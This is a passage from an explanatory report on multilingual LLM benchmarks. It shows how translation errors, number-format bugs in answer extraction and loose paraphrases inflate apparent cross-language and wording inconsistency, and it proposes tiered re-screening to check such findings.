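| An orange costs *5 less* than a watermelon | An orange costs *5 times less* |
| *Every second* glass costs 60% of the price | *Each additional* glass costs 60% |
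| On *Tuesday*, he walked 6 times as far as on Monday | On *Thursday*, he walked 6 times as far |

Most models solved the last problem despite its error, apparently by inferring the intended question. The researchers noticed the error only by reading the text.

They found the others by looking for translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate each one and check that the facts were preserved, then tested the models on the new version. If the models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the English. They changed 22 of the 250 English questions. One was wrong, and many of the others were ambiguous. For example, Kylie collects 25 shells on Monday and "2 times more" on Tuesday, which could mean 50 or 75. A model that answers 50 to one wording of this question and 75 to another may have understood both wordings.

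The program that read the models' answers caused a second problem, unrelated to meaning, because it was written for English number formats. It read the French "2.000", which means two thousand, as 2, and it marked answers in Bengali numerals as wrong. Fixing the program alone raised Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%, and correcting the questions as well raised it to 91.2%.

Peter and colleagues report the two corrections separately, which makes it possible to see what each contributed. These are GPT-5's scores:

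| Version of the test | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 80.0% | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| New answer extraction only | 97.6% | 90.0% | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| Corrected questions only | 99.6% | 88.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Both | 99.6% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

The gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, which is equivalent to three questions. About ten points of the improvement came from reading the answers properly and about six from correcting the questions. In German and Japanese, errors in the questions accounted for the whole gap.

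On the corrected test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored within two points of each other in their best and worst languages. Some weaker models still had real gaps between languages. GPT OSS 20B, for instance, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

The correction method may have narrowed the gap slightly too much. If a translation was accurate but hard to follow, the strong models might have failed it for a legitimate reason, and the researchers would then have replaced it with an easier one. Because they checked only the questions that the models failed, they also missed any errors that didn't prevent a correct answer. A bilingual review of every question, by people who hadn't seen the models' answers, would have avoided both problems but cost more. Still, the errors in the table are clear, and wrong answers to those questions shouldn't have counted against a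 model.

### Lower scores, similar rankings

Peter and colleagues repaired a test and ran it again. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the effect of translation errors statistically in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, using school, exam and mathematics questions that the program DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Some of the errors would ruin a moral test. In French, the answer option "Wrong" became *Faux*, which means false rather than immoral. In a Slovenian question about two scenarios, DeepL gave the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" the same translation.

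Their main analysis covers 4,993 answers from eight models to 651 translated questions. Four language models separately marked errors in the translations, and one of them, GPT-5.2, also marked problems in the English originals. The researchers then estimated how much less often models answered correctly when a translation contained at least one error. They adjusted for the language, the source of the question, the model, any problem in the English, and whether the same model had solved the English version.

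Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower when a translation contained an error, depending on which model had marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers, and the estimated drop for those answers was 6.8 points, so errors lowered overall accuracy by about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points.

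The 63% includes clumsy grammar and other minor faults, and most of the flagged errors evidently didn't change whether the model was right. The figure is therefore not a defect rate of the kind used in the bounds above.

The estimates also depend on how accurate the marking is. Professional translators checked 225 questions, and GPT-5.2's marks matched theirs moderately well (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Random marking mistakes would make the drop look smaller than it is. But long and difficult questions may have more errors, which would make the drop look larger.

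Thellmann and colleagues also predicted what each of the eight models would have scored without translation errors. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher, but the models' ranking barely changed. The stable ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because their formula assumes that an error lowers every model's odds of success by the same factor. Under that assumption, the ranking can hardly change, even if some models cope with errors better than others.

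The corrected mathematics test is a more direct check, and it supports them. Correcting the French questions raised all 11 models' scores by 7 to 10 points, but only two neighboring models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, swapped ranks. Fixing the answer extraction as well moved GPT-5 from tenth place to joint sixth.

Translation errors may lower the scores on a leaderboard without changing the ranking. These errors matter more in an invariance test, where the finding is usually the size of the score and the steadiest models may differ by less than the defect rate.

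### A deletion that a number check missed

Comparing the numbers in two versions of a mathematics problem is an easy way to screen for errors. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) used such a check on translated problems in 11 languages, and it caught some serious errors. In one Chinese problem, the translation made every apartment in five complexes vacant instead of eight in each, which changed the answer from 40 to 500.

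But the check missed another error in two problems about dogs. In the English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", and the question asks what percentage of the animals have spots. The Bengali and Chinese versions say only that each dog has 13 puppies. The check didn't catch this because all the numbers were still there. Without the mention of spots, 702 puppies no longer count as spotted, so the correct answer falls from 801/900, or 89%, to 99/900, or 11%.

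All 12 models scored zero on these problems in both languages. Many of them reasoned at length and arrived at 11%, which was correct for the text they were given. An invariance test would have recorded a model as inconsistent if it answered 89% in English and 11% in Bengali, even though it had read both versions correctly.

The error also distorted a finding about how models reason. Beesetty had Claude Sonnet 5 look for cases in which a model noticed an important detail and then dropped it. In a sample of wrong answers, Claude reported this 1.81 times as often as native speakers did. Without the test round that contained the dog problems, the ratio was 1.17. Claude was given the correct answer, 89%, and in at least one case it said the model had overlooked spots that were not in the Bengali text. The deletion doesn't explain the whole difference, since Claude and the native speakers also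 disagreed about the same problems in languages where the translation was sound.

Beesetty found the deletion by asking why disagreement was so large in a few languages and then reading the questions. A second Chinese reviewer, who didn't know about this finding, noted that the puppies' spots "were not mentioned". Two further automatic checks, based on sentence length and repeated words, were as likely to flag good translations as bad ones.

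Pairs on which every model fails, or every model changes its answer, are worth rechecking by hand, as long as some of the pairs with unchanged answers are rechecked too.

### When a translation is too easy

Translation errors usually make models look worse in other languages, but a translation can also make them look better. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that choose between fixed options, such as labeling a request harmful or not harmful. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on questions that people had translated or written, but only 0.6 points lower on questions that the researchers had translated with a language model.

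The two groups contained different tasks and languages, so the researchers also compared human and model translations of the same questions. They used two standard tests, Belebele for reading comprehension and XNLI for whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 questions per language:

| Test | English | Human translation | Model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (13 languages) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
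| XNLI (10 languages) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Accuracy was higher on the model's translation in all 23 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. The largest gaps shrank most. In Tamil, the loss on Belebele fell from 15.3 points to 6.2.

Du and colleagues suggest that a language model's translations stay close to the English, which makes them easier for other models to follow. If so, a test built this way underestimates the difficulty that people's ordinary wording would cause. But the human translations may also contain more mistakes, as those in MGSM did, in which case the smaller loss measured with the model's translations is more accurate. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but bilingual reviewers could by checking both versions for errors without knowing which was which. The comparison also used only one model to translate.

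Mixing human and machine translation can create a false difference between languages. On safety questions, the models lost 15 points in Swahili and 5 in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to the toxicity questions, which people had translated into Swahili and a model had translated into Tamil.

*The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* makes the two opposing effects explicit. In this paper, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) write the difference between a model's score on a translated test and its score on an ideal, naturally worded version as

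inflation from leftover English cues + loss from errors in meaning

The second term is negative, so the two terms can cancel. If leftover English adds four points to the score and errors subtract four, the score is correct even though the translation is flawed. The same can happen to an invariance score, because a translation that stays too close to the English hides some changes of answer while errors add others. The bounds at the start of this section allow for the errors but not for variants that are too easy.

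Lin and colleagues' own evidence that English phrasing left in translations inflates scores is weak. They had a model rewrite 119 translated Chinese questions in more natural Chinese. If the leftover English had been helping, scores should have fallen, but they rose by an average of 2.5 points (interval −1.7 to 7.1). The rise was largest, about 10 points, on questions chosen because at least one model had answered the English version correctly but the Chinese version incorrectly. Models would have answered some of these correctly on a second attempt by luck alone.

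### Repeating the analysis with stricter screening

Some findings of inconsistency persist when the prompts are checked more carefully. Faghih and colleagues repeated part of their study of reworded questions to find out whether loose paraphrases had caused the inconsistency. Originally, GPT-4.1-mini was the only language model judging whether a paraphrase kept its meaning. In the repeat, which covered the arithmetic questions, a second model, either GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5, also had to approve each paraphrase. People's agreement with the screening rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%.

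The table gives the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its majority result across the paraphrases:

| Model | One judge | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

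Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the screening is. This is clearly right for the weaker models. But for the steadiest ones, the rate fell by between a quarter and a half with GPT-5 as the second judge, as expected from the arithmetic of the bounds. The exact proportions are uncertain because, with about 1,000 questions, the falls amount to only 8 to 13 questions per model.

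Their stricter measure, whether any two wordings of a question got conflicting results, is more vulnerable to undetected meaning changes. GPT-4.1 had such conflicts on 15% of the arithmetic questions under the original screening. If people were right to reject 7.6% of the paraphrases, and the bad ones were spread at random, about half the questions would have had at least one. Bad paraphrases could then in principle account for every conflict, though many of these paraphrases surely left the answer unchanged.

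In a contrasting example from Lin and colleagues, a model checked all the rewritten Chinese questions and passed every one. One of the researchers then read 50 and rejected one, which had lost a list of statements that the question depended on. A second person passed only 46, objecting among other things to a confusion between a half-sister and a stepsister. The estimated benefit of natural wording was 2.2 points on the questions the first person had passed, but 0.9 on those both had passed. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero, and an estimate that more than halves when three questions are removed is unreliable.

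Repeating an analysis in this way is cheap, because the model has to answer each prompt only once. The researcher decides on the levels before seeing any answers and then recalculates the score for each. For the nurse prompts, the levels might be:

1. all pairs that passed the automatic screen
2. pairs that a majority of raters accepted
3. pairs that every rater accepted
4. pairs for which no rater reported a difference on any dimension of the checklist

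Researchers should report the number of pairs behind each score and, ideally, compare the same source prompts at every level. Otherwise the score may fall simply because the hard dilemmas have dropped out. If they are testing for any conflict within a set of variants, they should also try removing the same number of variants at random, since smaller sets have fewer chances to conflict.

Suppose a model changes its answer on 8% of pairs at the first level, 5% at the second, and 4.8% at the third and fourth. Meaning drift probably explains much of the 8%, and the remaining 5% or so looks like sensitivity to wording. If the rates were instead 8%, 5%, 3% and 1%, the researcher could not yet say that the model had a problem. Strict raters may also have rejected extensive rewordings that kept the meaning, which are the ones most likely to change a model's answer, so someone should read the pairs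 that changed the answer and were dropped between levels.
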